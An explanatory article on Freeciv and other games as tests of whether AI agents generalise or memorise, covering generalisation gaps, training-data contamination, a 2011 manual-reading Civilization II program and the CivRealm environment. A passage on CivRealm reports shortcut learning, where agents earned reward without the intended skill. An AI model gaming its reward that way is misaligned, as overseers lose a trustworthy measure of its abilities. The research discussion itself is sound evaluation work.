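# Civilization-style strategy games as tests of whether AI agents generalise or memorise

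## Civilization-style games and the difference between generalising and memorising

Civilization-style games are turn-based strategy games in which each player starts with a few units on a mostly unknown map and builds an empire over thousands of years of game time. The genre is also called 4X, short for explore, expand, exploit and exterminate. Its best-known series is Sid Meier's *Civilization*. Freeciv, an open-source game first released in 1996, plays most like *Civilization II*, and anyone can edit its maps and rules.

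A program that plays a Civilization-style game well may have learned how the game works, or it may be repeating what it saw in earlier games or in text. Researchers try to tell the two apart by changing the game and observing how the program's play changes. How much they learn depends on what they change and what the program had already seen.

### How a game runs

Freeciv's manual describes a typical opening in which the player starts in 4000 BC with an explorer and a couple of settlers, on a map that is blank except for the land next to them. The rest of the map appears as units travel, but the player learns of later changes in a region only when a unit goes back there. Each turn, every unit receives movement points, which it uses to move and act and cannot save. All players move at once, so a unit that uses its points early in the turn may have none left when an enemy arrives.

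Settlers matter most at the start. A player can turn a settlers unit into a city on any land except glacier or mountain, and the unit becomes the city's first citizen. Under the classic rules of Freeciv, a city can use the 21 tiles in the 5×5 square around it, minus the corners. The centre tile produces automatically, but every other tile needs a citizen to work it. Worked tiles yield food, production and trade. Each citizen eats two food a turn, and a surplus gradually grows the city. Production goes into buildings, soldiers or more settlers, while trade becomes gold, research or luxuries that keep citizens content.

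Research brings new technologies, which unlock new buildings and units. Players can also bargain over technologies, ceasefires and alliances. A player wins by destroying every rival or by landing the first spacecraft at Alpha Centauri. If nobody has launched one by the year 2000, the surviving civilization with the highest score wins.

### Two kinds of agent

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, playing many games and adjusting itself to raise a numerical reward. If those games all take place on the same few maps, the agent can raise its reward by learning what works on those particular maps.

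The clearest measurements of this come from CoinRun, a much simpler platform game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built it for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), with a generator that can produce practically endless levels, each from a numerical seed. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an unlimited stream, and tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on the unseen ones, and some loss was still noticeable at 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports experiments on several small games in which agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and unseen levels. A Civilization-style map is far larger than a CoinRun level,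 so these counts do not carry over, but they are reason to suspect that an agent trained on a handful of maps has memorised them.

Such an agent can fit fixed rules as well as fixed maps. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simulated physics tasks and then changed how the world responds to actions (its dynamics). Their standard agent scored well in training and significantly lower in the altered worlds. The same could happen in a strategy game. If the price of a settler never varies during training, the agent has no incentive to take it into account.

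A language-model agent is a large language model that reads the game state as text and chooses actions. It may never have played a turn, but it was probably trained on text about the game, because players have been writing advice about Civilization and its relatives for decades. Hohensee's *The Freeciv playing HOWTO*, a guide included with Freeciv's source code, advises that in the opening "Every city should be churning out settlers". *The First Turn*, a guide for the modern offshoot Freeciv21, likewise urges players to expand as fast as possible once they have their first five cities.

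There is evidence that models absorb this sort of material. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) quizzed frontier models on Pokémon games. The models answered almost perfectly about the official and heavily documented *Pokémon Red*, but got fewer than 30% right on questions about how to progress through two scarcely documented fan-made games. When the researchers had an agent play the fan-made games, it failed to reach the first milestone in either. That failure may not be due to missing guide knowledge, since models in the same project also failed more than half of a set of short tasks in ten official games, largely because they misread the screen. The quiz is cleaner evidence because it involves no play.

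### Where and when to found a city

Consider one decision: a player has a settlers unit and must choose where to found the next city, and how soon.

An agent might choose a city site by *map recall*, walking four tiles east to the river because that worked when it played the same map before. On a new map, four tiles east may be open sea, where it can't build a city. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation in a similar way, as near-exact retrieval of something already seen, which typically fails under anything more than small surface changes.

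*Strategy recall* is more robust. The agent follows familiar advice, such as "expand early" or Hohensee's tip to build on horses or near fish. This advice isn't tied to a particular map, so it works about as well on a new one, and an agent that knows nothing else could score well on many unseen maps.

*Reasoning about mechanics* means working out the action from the rules and the position. A city with *n* citizens works *n* + 1 tiles, because the centre tile needs no citizen. Suppose building settlers removes *k* citizens from a city, and the new city they found starts with one citizen, working two tiles. The old city loses *k* tiles and the new one adds two, for a net change of 2 − *k*. Settlers usually take one citizen, so the player gains one tile.

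If the settlers walk for five turns, the old city works one fewer tile for those five turns, a loss of five tile-turns. Once the new city is founded, the player gains one tile a turn and makes up the loss in five more turns. Founding the city earlier leaves more turns to benefit after that, which is why "expand early" is good advice. A richer site further away has to make up two tile-turns for every extra turn of walking, because both of the new city's tiles start producing a turn later.

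If the rules change so that settlers use up two citizens, a five-turn walk loses ten tile-turns, and the net gain afterwards is zero. On tile count alone, the player never recovers the loss. Expansion might still be right, because small cities need less food to grow and because a neighbour will take land that the player leaves empty. But the agent can no longer rely on the old maxim and has to work out whether expansion is right here.

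| How the agent decides | Familiar map, usual price | New map, usual price | New map, settlers cost two citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map recall | Goes to the remembered site and does well | Goes to the same coordinates and does badly | Does badly |
| Strategy recall | Expands early and does well | Expands early and does well | Expands early regardless of the price |
| Reasoning about mechanics | Expands early and does well | Expands early and does well | Expands only where growth or land repays the cost |

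The middle column shows a problem with much testing. Good play on new maps rules out map recall, but an agent that recalls strategies and one that reasons would make the same moves there. *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists random maps, varied numbers of players and units, and modified rules together as ways to make agents reason rather than remember, but on this account only some of those changes do so. Extra players or starting units are an intermediate case. On a crowded map, for instance, free land runs out sooner, which makes "expand early" better advice and so does little to expose an agent that merely repeats it.

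Outside strategy games, there is direct evidence of models sticking to a familiar rule after being told of a new one. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested small mathematical models on problems with an altered order of operations. A model with seven billion parameters fell from 74.8% accuracy on a comparison set to 41.2% on problems with such contrary-to-fact rules. In the paper's example, it kept using the standard order, which is the mistake in the last column of the table's second row. Models of that size are well behind those of late 2026, so the result is more useful for illustrating the mistake than for estimating how often current models make it.

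Rewording a game's rules is a weaker test of generalisation than changing them. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe and Nim by redescribing the rules while keeping every position and legal move equivalent. Models played 100 games per version, and the disguises mostly made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models had only stored positions in their usual form. However, the summaries of their reasoning often named the hidden game, and the paper acknowledges that a model that recognises the game might then use remembered strategy. Similarly, a Freeciv ruleset that renames settlers "pilgrims" but keeps their price the same requires no new calculation.

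Changing the number of citizens needed to found a city doesn't guarantee that an agent can't rely on memory, because people have written about such changes too. In a 2004 essay on the Freeciv wiki, the player Mike Jing set out the tile arithmetic for when a new city takes one citizen, and used it to explain "city smallpox", the strategy of covering the map with tiny cities. Jing called it practically the only way to win at the time. A later note on the essay says rule changes in version 2 ended that advantage. A model may therefore have read both that rapid expansion always wins and that it no longer does. The surest way to test whether an agent's choice follows the rule in force is to try several numbers of citizens, including ones nobody would normally play with.

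### The generalisation gap

It helps to write down exactly what varies. The conditions of one game can be put as a tuple,

*c* = (map, players, starting units, ruleset).

The map comes from a seed and the generator's settings. "Players" covers the number of players and who or what controls each one. The ruleset is the set of data files that define costs, units, buildings and so on. Anything outside the tuple, such as the turn limit, the scoring or the prompts and tools around a language model, must either stay the same across the comparison or be added to the tuple. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this kind of description a "context" in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A context stays fixed during a game and can differ between games.

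The generalisation gap is then a subtraction:

gap = average score over training conditions − average score over held-out conditions.

"Held-out" conditions are ones not used in training or tuning. The reference player is a program of known design that plays under the same conditions to show how hard they are. The scores in the following example are invented.

| Player | Training conditions | New maps, same ruleset | New maps, dearer settlers |
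|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 120 | 90 | 50 |
| Reference player | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Random player | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent scores 30 points lower on new maps than on its training maps, and 70 points lower when settlers also cost more. The first 30 points look like dependence on the training maps, since the reference player lost nothing on new maps. The other 40 may only mean that everyone scores less when settlers cost more, since the reference player also loses 40 points under the new rule.

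A player that moves at random has learned nothing, yet the gap between its training and test scores is zero. The gap can also be misleading if the test set happens to be easier or harder than the training set. Kirk and colleagues raise both problems and recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score, never instead of it.

The reference player also needs to be chosen carefully, because the obvious candidate, the hand-written AI built into the game, can play very differently when the rules change. In *Test of influence of settlers' pop(ulation)_cost=2 on AI*, a forum post about Freeciv 2.4.1, Iksp (2014) described doubling the number of citizens needed to create settlers to two. On a vast map with ten civilizations, nearly all the built-in AIs stopped expanding after a few cities, while on a smaller map one of them went on to colonise widely. This was one player's informal trial, and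 Iksp had also removed the settlers' upkeep and started everyone with all technologies and maximum money, so the results can't be attributed to the doubled requirement alone. The post also doesn't establish whether stopping was a mistake. If it was, using the built-in AI as the reference would make the new conditions look harder than they are, and an agent that also failed to adapt would look better than it should.

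### More of the same, or something new

Held-out conditions can resemble the training conditions closely or hardly at all. Suppose an agent trains on 200 maps from one generator, with four players and settlers that each use up the usual number of citizens. A 201st map from the same generator is a new condition of a familiar kind, but requiring three citizens per settler is a new kind of condition, because the number never varied in training and the agent had no chance to learn how a different one would affect the game.

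Training on a range of conditions makes the boundary less sharp. If an agent has trained in games where a settler uses up one, two or four citizens, it must interpolate when a settler uses up three and extrapolate when a settler uses up six. A combination of conditions can also be new. For example, an agent may have trained on small maps with few players and large maps with many, but never on a small map with many players. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a separate case because it tests whether an agent can put familiar parts together in an unfamiliar way.

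Kirk and colleagues criticise tests that vary only the seed. A seed changes many features of a level at once, so the researcher cannot tell which of them caused a failure. If the agent trains on nearly all seeds and is tested on the few held out, the test detects memorisation of levels but little else. They recommend combining random generation with settings that the researcher controls directly. Freeciv allows this because it has a seed for the map and separate options for features such as the shape of the islands, the amount of mountain and the number of settlers each player starts with, as well as the ruleset itself. Of the 55 environments Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 could vary the starting situation, but only 19 could vary the dynamics, or how the world works.

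### Contamination

All of this assumes that someone knows the training conditions. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the experimenter usually knows them because they chose them. For a language model, the first term of the subtraction is missing, because the developers trained it on an enormous body of text, usually unpublished, and outsiders cannot list the maps, rules and strategies that text covers. Even with a complete list, someone would have to judge how many conditions a strategy guide's advice covers, since a guide is not a game played under some condition *c*.

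Contamination means that the training data contains test material or advice about it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations, blog posts and solution write-ups as well as exact copies. The indirect forms are the bigger worry for strategy games, because a newly generated map has no existing copy, but the advice that wins on it may exist in hundreds of versions.

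In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied how far indirect material can raise a score, using Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. They searched for "semantic duplicates", training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach what is needed to answer it. Every problem in one set of basic programming exercises had at least one. Standard data-cleaning filters missed nearly all of these duplicates, and no single method removed more than 6.5%.

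The researchers then trained models on artificial duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark, mixed in at about the rate they estimated for real data, 4 items in 10,000. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In their wider experiments, such gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, although some of those benchmarks were poor matches. They call this pattern shallow generalisation. They did not study games, but a model trained on enough writing about Freeciv might similarly improve on every Freeciv map, including newly generated ones, without improving at an unfamiliar strategy game. Testing it on held-out map seeds would not reveal this limitation.

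Outside researchers cannot search the training data of closed models. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French language models, concludes that nobody can make grounded assumptions about contamination in models trained on proprietary data. Researchers can still test whether a model recognises a game. *OmniGameArena* (2026) built twelve new games and showed a model screenshots from these and from older benchmarks, asking it to name each game and describe its mechanics. The games in existing benchmarks were highly recognisable, and the model could describe how they worked from memory. Such a test can show that a model knows a game but cannot rule it out, since the model might recognise a game's rules even if it does not recognise a picture of it.

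Researchers can still measure the difference between a language model's play under well-documented conditions and under altered ones. This difference resembles a generalisation gap, but it can be too large or too small. If the altered conditions are harder for everybody, it overstates the model's reliance on recall, though comparison with a good reference player can correct for that. If the model has also read about the altered conditions, the difference understates its reliance on recall. A reference player cannot correct for this, and the best protection is to use rules that nobody had written down when the model's training ended.

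## An early case: learning Civilization II by reading its manual

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2011), published before large language models existed, describes a program that played *Civilization II* with help from the game's official manual. The program started without knowing which words in the manual referred to which things in the game, and learned this by playing. A longer version with the same title (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) adds experiments and corrects some of the results.

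The researchers ran the game in Freeciv because they needed access to the code. Each game had two players and a map of 1,000 squares, the smallest Freeciv allows. The opponent was Freeciv's built-in AI at Normal, the middle of five difficulty levels. The program controlled about 18 units on average, each with about 15 possible actions, so there were roughly 10²¹ possible combinations each turn. To handle this many, it treated each unit's choice of action as independent of the others.

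### Choosing a move by simulation

Monte-Carlo search estimates how good a move is by trying it in simulated games. On every turn, the program copied the current game and played 500 continuations, or roll-outs, each lasting 20 turns. The simulated opponent was also the built-in AI. Playing every roll-out to the end would have taken too long, so the program judged each one by dividing its game score after 20 turns by the opponent's. In the real game, it made the move whose roll-outs had the highest average ratio.

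Five hundred roll-outs cover almost none of the 10²¹ combinations, so the program had to learn along the way which moves were worth trying. It used an action-value function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the final score ratio if the player takes action *a* in state *s*. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *w* · *f*(*s*, *a*).

Here *f* is a list of features, such as "the action is to found a city and the tile has a river", and *w* holds a weight for each. After a roll-out ended with ratio *R*, the program corrected the weights:

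change in *w* = *α* (*R* − *Q*) *f*(*s*, *a*),

where *α* is a small constant. Suppose *Q* is 1.1 for founding a city by a river, and a roll-out that begins this way ends at 1.3. The weights on the features present rise slightly, and later roll-outs become more likely to try the same thing. The program usually took the action with the highest *Q* and occasionally a random one, in case its estimates were wrong.

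Before the next turn, the program discarded all its weights and began learning again. Branavan and colleagues found no benefit in carrying what it had learned from one turn to the next, possibly because a new technology can change the game so much.

### Using the manual

The manual has 2,083 sentences on the rules, the interface and basic strategy. One of them recommends building cities on plains or grassland with a river. Few sentences matter to any one decision, so for each action it considered, the program selected a single sentence. It gave sentence *i* a score, *u* · *φᵢ*, from features that pair words in the sentence with the action and the state of the game. Other features count the words that match the game's own labels, such as "settlers". The scores become probabilities:

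*p*(sentence *i*) ∝ exp(*u* · *φᵢ*).

A sentence that scores one point more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be the one selected.

The program next labelled each word in the sentence as describing an action, as describing a state, or as background, using a similar formula with its own weights, *v*. In the paper's example, "Use settlers to irrigate land near your city", the action words are "settlers" and "irrigate", and the state words are "land", "near" and "city". The action-value function then used features that combined these labelled words with the game, such as "the action is to irrigate, and 'irrigate' is an action word". If roll-outs with irrigation went well, the link between the word and the action grew stronger.

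The program learned *u*, *v* and *w* together from the difference between *R* and *Q*. Nobody told it which sentences were relevant or what any word meant. MIT News' *Computer learns language by playing games* (2011) described it as starting with "virtually no prior knowledge" of the task or the language. This slightly understates what it was given, because the researchers chose the types of feature and used an existing program, the Stanford parser, to analyse the grammar of every sentence.

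### Win rates with and without text

In the main test, each version played 200 games capped at 100 turns, and games undecided by then did not count as wins. The full system won 53.7% of its games, while a version with the simple weighted sum and no text won 17.3%. Winning this quickly is hard. When the built-in AI played itself, neither side won within 100 turns.

The researchers also had the main versions play 100 games each to the end. The full system won 65.4%, against 31.5% for the best version without text. The 2011 paper had reported 78.8% and 62.2%, from 50 games each, but the team later discovered that a bug in Freeciv had inflated these rates by crashing more of the games the program was losing. The corrected rates are lower, but the full system's lead grew from 17 points to 34.

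All versions learned the same basic plan, though they differed in how well they carried it out. The plan was an early rush, which meant developing a few technologies, building an army and capturing the opponent's cities as fast as possible. This was the fastest way to beat this opponent, and the program mostly couldn't carry out plans that require units to coordinate, because it treated them as independent. The manual therefore helped with one style of play against one opponent, which is much less than learning Civilization strategy in general.

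### Whether the content of the manual mattered

A program that reads a manual also has a larger network and more features, and either might explain its success. Branavan and colleagues tested these explanations by removing or damaging parts of the system.

| Version | Games won within 100 turns |
|---|---|
| Full system with the manual | 53.7% |
| Manual for the first 50 turns only | 53.3% |
| Manual, but no matching of words to the game's labels | 49.0% |
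| Manual, but no labelling of words as action or state | 46.7% |
| Manual, with random word labels | 44% |
| Manual with its words shuffled | 40.3% |
| Manual, with word labelling but no grammatical analysis | 39.6% |
| No text, similar four-layer network | 26.1% |
| No text, simple weighted sum | 17.3% |

The four-layer network without text could represent more complicated relationships than a weighted sum, and this raised the win rate by about 9 points. The network's shape therefore cannot fully explain the full system's higher win rate. However, the network without text had fewer hidden units than the full system, so the comparison does not rule out size as an explanation.

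To test whether the manual's content mattered, the researchers moved its words to random positions throughout the document. The network stayed the same size and every word occurred as often as before, but the sentences no longer gave any advice. This version won 40.3% of its games. The 13-point difference from the full system is statistically significant and is the best evidence that the content mattered.

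It also means that about half of the full system's lead over the text-free network remained when the text was nonsense. Gardner (2011) made this criticism in *First post! Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, a blog post written soon after the paper appeared. Gardner suggested that the model may simply have needed the extra non-linearity that any text would give it, and was less impressed by the result for that reason.

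Gardner's explanation is plausible, but shuffling does not remove everything useful from the manual. A string of random words containing "irrigate" can still match the game action of that name. Some of the shuffled version's success may therefore have come from the manual's vocabulary, in which case 13 points is too low an estimate of what the text contributed. Replacing the manual with an unrelated document of the same length would have helped to settle this, but the researchers report no such games.

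The researchers tested how the program selected sentences by mixing the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and counting how often it chose one from the manual. It did so 71.8% of the time on average and 94.2% in the first 25 turns, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. This rules out indiscriminate selection, at least early in the game. It doesn't show that the program found the right advice within the manual, which is much harder than telling a game manual from a newspaper.

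The manual is written for beginners and mostly covers the opening, which may explain why accuracy fell later in the game. Taking the manual away after turn 50 made almost no difference to the win rate, which fits this explanation. In another test, the researchers supplied random portions of the manual, and the win rate rose roughly in proportion to the amount of text. That is hard to explain if the text only made the network bigger.

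The program did not depend on being told which words in the manual matched the names of things in the game. Only 135 of the game's 256 labels appear in the manual, and the program still won 49.0% of its games without the features that matched them. It could therefore learn connections between words and the game from the roll-outs.

The evidence on sentence structure is weaker. Without word labels, the program won 46.7% of its games, which was not significantly different from the full system, according to the 2011 paper. That was only 6 percentage points better than with the shuffled manual, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 200 games each. When the program labelled words without grammatical analysis, it did no better than with shuffled text. Much of the benefit from the manual's content seems to have depended on grammar that the program got from the parser rather than learned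 by playing.

The full system still won by a wide margin when the researchers compared versions at equal time per turn, even though the text slowed each roll-out and a simpler program could have run more of them in that time. Extra computing time therefore doesn't explain the full system's advantage either.

According to MIT News, some audience members at the team's presentation of the work objected that more sophisticated learning systems would have done better than the ones used for comparison. Eugene Charniak, a computer scientist at Brown University, replied that this hardly mattered, because the important point was that the program had extracted useful information from the manual. The team's companion paper, *Non-Linear Monte-Carlo Search in Civilization II*, partly answers the objection by reporting that even the weighted sum was more efficient than Monte-Carlo tree search, a standard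 method. Charniak's reply seems right on the question of whether the text helped, since the relevant comparison is between the same program with the real manual and with a damaged one.

### One starting position and one set of rules

None of these experiments tested the program on a new map or new rules. Branavan and colleagues started every game from the same initial state, against the same opponent, and to the best of their knowledge their modified Freeciv had the same rules as the standard version. In the notation of the previous section, there was only one condition *c*, so there is no generalisation gap to calculate.

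The program relearned on each turn instead of having a separate training phase. Branavan's doctoral thesis, *Grounding Linguistic Analysis in Control Applications* (2012), considers the more usual design, in which a program learns from a set of training games and then plays test games with what it has learned. Branavan rejected that design because one function would have to cover every situation that can arise in Civilization, which would take a far larger model. Relearning on each turn avoids this but requires much more simulation.

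Relearning also rules out ordinary map recall. The program played 200 games from the same starting position, but it couldn't remember a good city site from an earlier game, or even from the previous turn. It did, however, have a working copy of the game. A saved game presumably includes the parts of the map that the player hasn't seen, so hidden terrain and enemy units could still affect the results of the program's roll-outs, even though its features were limited to what a human player could observe. An agent without a simulator would have to explore to get this information.

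The simulator might also have made the program fairly robust to new rules. If settlers had used up two citizens, every roll-out would have applied that rule, and the program could have learned to ignore advice in the manual that no longer helped. But this is a guess, as nobody has reported running such an experiment. It would also test the simulator more than the program's reading, unless the researchers changed the manual to match and compared the program's play with the old and new texts.

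In *RTFM*, Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019) ran a test of this kind in a much smaller game. They class the 2011 Civilization work among studies in which the world always responds to actions in the same way. In their game, a player on a grid must pick up the right weapon and attack the right monster. A document states which weapons beat which monsters, and both the rules and the document change in every episode. The test used assignments of monsters and weapons that never occurred in training, so memorising the training assignments would not help an agent.

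On the simplest version, their agent won 84% of training games and 83% of games under held-out rules, with large differences between runs. Agents with other designs won at most 49% under held-out rules. This is direct evidence of an agent using a written rule it had not seen before, which the Civilization experiments could not provide. However, the new rules were similar in kind to the training rules. The pairings changed, but the agent always had to find a weapon and defeat a monster with it.

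### A manual that the model may already have read

Unlike the 2011 program, a language model that plays Freeciv today carries what it learned in training from turn to turn, and its training data may include the *Civilization II* manual.

This makes the controls from 2011 much harder to interpret. Branavan and colleagues knew exactly what text their program had, so they could shuffle the manual and be sure that no intact copy remained. Shuffling a manual in a language model's prompt does not change any copy the model may have absorbed in training. If the model played just as well with the shuffled manual, it might not have used the manual at all, or might already have known its contents.

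*GPTNT* (2026) shows that this is a practical problem. The researchers tested models on *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, a 2015 bomb-defusal game whose solutions depend on rules in a manual. When they withheld the manual, every model still drew on knowledge of the game from its training, and a GPT model appeared to know enough to solve all ten missions with one type of wire puzzle. Withholding a published manual therefore doesn't give a true "no text" condition for a language model. Later researchers avoided the problem by writing new games with their own rulebooks.

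## CivRealm: random maps, varied forces and editable rules in Freeciv

In the *Civilization II* experiments, every game began from the same position under the same rules. CivRealm, an environment that connects AI agents to Freeciv, lets researchers change both. Qi and colleagues built it at BIGAI, a research institute in Beijing, and presented it partly as a test of generalisation.

CivRealm claims that random maps, varied numbers of players and units, and modified rulesets force an agent to reason about the game's mechanics, because it can no longer rely solely on "memorized experiences and public knowledge". Memorised experiences would include map recall, and strategy recall draws on public knowledge, so the changes are supposed to counter both.

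An agent can still rely on memorised strategies when only the map changes. New rules are the change most likely to make those strategies wrong, so how well the experiments test generalisation depends largely on whether they changed the rules.

### The environment and its size

Freeciv runs on a server, and CivRealm passes the state of the game to the agent and the agent's actions back to the server. Reinforcement-learning agents receive the state as arrays of numbers and language-model agents receive it as text, so both kinds can play the same game. The agent gets roughly the information a human player would see, including which areas of the map are unexplored. CivRealm lets a unit target only its own tile or one of the eight around it, to keep the number of choices manageable.

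The full game has 87 technologies, 68 types of building, 52 types of unit and six forms of government, and a ruleset can alter all of these. Qi and colleagues estimate that the game can be in about 3 × 10¹⁵ different states on turn 5, when a player has two settlers, two workers and an explorer. This figure is the product of about 5 × 10⁷ distinguishable ways the settlers can have moved or founded cities, about 66,000 arrangements of the workers, and 961 tiles the explorer can be on.

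The late-game estimate is based on 100 units and 50 cities. If each unit can stand on any of 1,000 tiles, the units alone have 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, arrangements. Ten possible sites for each city multiply this by 10⁵⁰. Each city may also have any combination of 20 improvements, which gives about a million possibilities per city and 10³⁰⁰ for all 50. The product of all three figures is 10⁶⁵⁰. A similar calculation for a single turn, with ten options per unit and 20 per city, gives about 10¹⁶⁵ combinations of actions (the paper gives 10¹⁶⁶).

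No agent could store a response to each of these positions, but an agent still might not need to reason, because a short rule such as "expand early" applies to an enormous number of them.

Qi and colleagues cite figures suggesting that players become reasonably good at Civilization within 23 hours, which is at most four full games. By then they have seen only about four maps, so remembering maps can't explain how they manage on a fifth. Unlike an untrained program, though, they already know what rivers and armies are and can read a guide.

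### The mini-game generator

A full game can take a person several days, so CivRealm also has mini-games that each isolate one part of it. There are ten types, counting land battles set in different ages as one, and the researchers generated 10,000 instances of each.

| Mini-game | Task | What the generator randomises |
|---|---|---|
| SettlerBuildCity | Found a city on good land | Terrain, resources, starting position of units |
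| WorkerBuildInfra | Improve the land around cities | Terrain, resources, city positions, number and positions of units |
| CityTileWonder | Assign citizens to tiles so that a city finishes a world wonder (a unique building) sooner | Terrain, resources, positions of units and cities, technology |
| TransBuildCity | Ship settlers to another continent and found a city | Positions of terrain, resources and units |
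| Land battles | Destroy the enemy's units | Terrain, resources, types, numbers and positions of units |
| Attacking or defending a city (two types) | Capture an enemy city, or hold one for a set time | As in land battles, plus city positions |
| Naval battles (two types) | Destroy the enemy's fleet | Terrain, resources, numbers and positions of units |
| TradeTechs | Exchange technologies with another civilization | Technologies held by each side |

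Everything in the right-hand column is part of the starting position. The mini-games use the same rulesets as the full game, with smaller maps and fewer players. In the tuple *c*, the map and starting units vary between instances, but the ruleset stays the same.

Instances of the same type are also fairly similar. According to BIGAI's *Create new Mini-Game*, a guide to adding mini-games, the generator makes maps by random walk, moving from tile to tile and changing the terrain, resources and shape of the land. It then places units in clusters. A new battle is therefore similar to those an agent has already seen if it trained on battles from this generator.

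Qi and colleagues sort the instances into three difficulty bands. In battles, the band depends on the number of enemy units divided by the number of the agent's own:

| Band | Enemy units ÷ own units |
|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Normal | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Hard | 1.1 to 2 |

For TransBuildCity, the difference is time: 15 turns on easy, ten on normal and five on hard. For TradeTechs, it is the skill level of the built-in AI. The remaining development games depend on how rich the land is, with each tile valued at

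*ρ* = 0.4 × food + 0.4 × production + 0.2 × trade.

The values of the six best tiles are added. A total above 7 counts as easy, 2.5 or less as hard, and anything between as normal. A tile that yields two food and one production is worth 1.2, so six of them total 7.2, just enough to count as easy.

These bands are only a rough guide to difficulty. The battle bands count units but ignore their attack and defence strengths, which the generator also varies, so eight strong enemies could be harder to beat than twelve weak ones. A reference player's win rate on each instance would measure difficulty more directly.

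### One battle from start to finish

BIGAI's tutorial *minigame usage* shows the start of a battle log. The agent has 11 units, the enemy has 12, and the limit is 50 turns. The ratio of enemy to agent units is about 1.09, near the top of the normal band.

The score is the agent's number of units minus the enemy's, so it starts at −1. The agent wins when its score reaches a goal, which is equal to its own number of units and so starts at 11. Written out, the condition is

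own units − enemy units ≥ own units,

and this is true only when the enemy has no units left. Suppose the agent destroys four enemies and loses one unit. It now has ten against eight and a score of 2, still well short of the goal. If it eventually destroys the last enemy with five of its own units left, the score is 5, the goal is 5, and the agent wins. This assumes that the goal falls as the agent loses units. If the goal stayed at 11, a single loss would make victory impossible, whereas Qi and colleagues require only that no enemy units remain.

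The log comes from an agent that chooses its actions at random. It first sets Conscription as a research goal, which is unlikely to matter in a 50-turn battle, and then moves one unit. Both actions happen in turn 1, because each action counts as a step, not a turn. BIGAI warns that random agents rarely win battles.

An agent can't win many of these battles by repeating a fixed sequence of moves, since the units and terrain change each time. It could still do well with general habits, such as attacking with whichever units were strong in training. A researcher could test whether it had learned how combat works by editing the ruleset so that a strong type of unit became weak and a weak type strong. CivRealm's numerical observations include every unit's attack and defence strength, so the agent would have the information it needed to adapt.

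### What the reinforcement-learning agents learned

Qi and colleagues used a neural network inspired by AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program, and trained it with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained a new agent from scratch for each mini-game and difficulty level, for over 40,000 steps, and repeated each run with three random seeds. (These seeds control chance in the training itself and are not map seeds.)

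The agents succeeded about 90% of the time on CityTileWonder and did similarly well on a few other development games, but most mini-games were harder. The agents learned best when rewards came immediately and little planning was needed, and they struggled when rewards were rare or late.

It is hard to know how impressive 90% is. BIGAI says random agents sometimes win development mini-games but doesn't report how often they win CityTileWonder. CivRealm's rule-based assistant would be a natural comparison for SettlerBuildCity, but BIGAI doesn't report its success rate either.

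The paper doesn't report separate scores for training and held-out instances, so its results can't be used to calculate a generalisation gap. This may matter less than it seems to, because 40,000 steps would cover only about 70 full-length battles, given that moving 11 units once a turn for 50 turns takes 550 steps. If each game was drawn at random from the thousands available, the agent would seldom have met the same instance twice, and its success rate during training would be close to its success rate on unseen instances. But the paper doesn't explain how the instances were chosen, and an agent that trained on a small, repeated set could have learned those maps.

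On hard SettlerBuildCity, Qi and colleagues observed *shortcut learning*, in which an agent earns reward without acquiring the skill the task is supposed to test, in this case comparing the land around possible city sites. They don't describe the shortcut, but settlers may usually have started near land that was good enough to pass, so that an agent could often succeed by founding a city at once, whatever the terrain.

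Testing such an agent on unseen maps from the same generator would not expose the shortcut, because the settlers would still start near good land. The agent relies on a feature that all the maps share, rather than on recall of a particular map. A researcher would have to remove that feature, for example by starting the settlers on poor land a few tiles from a much richer site. A generator can produce endless maps that all reward the same shortcut, which is a further reason for caution about random maps.

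In the full game, Qi and colleagues trained agents for over 2 million steps. Scores rose, mainly because the agents learned to produce units. The game score is a weighted sum that includes population, technologies and units built, so a new unit raises it quickly. More cities would have made research and wealth grow faster, but the agents kept to building units because settlers reduce a city's population, and therefore the score, before the new city makes up for the loss.

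How much founding a city lowers an agent's score in the short run depends on the ruleset. Settlers use up two citizens under the Civ2Civ3 ruleset and one under the classic rules, according to *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026). The estimate of the game's size assumes Civ2Civ3, but the account of the training runs doesn't specify a ruleset. If the agents trained under Civ2Civ3, founding a city would have lowered their score more in the short run, giving them even less incentive to try it. The same paper also found Freeciv's scoreboard misleading in about a quarter of the pairs of positions that could be judged.

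This was more a failure to learn than a failure to generalise, because the agents played badly in the conditions they trained on and had little skill to carry over to new ones. An agent that had only memorised the rule "expand early" would probably have done better.

### Two language-model agents

Both language-model agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was far from the strongest available when the paper appeared in 2024. The researchers did not train it further, so its information about Freeciv came from its original training data, its prompts and a searchable database.

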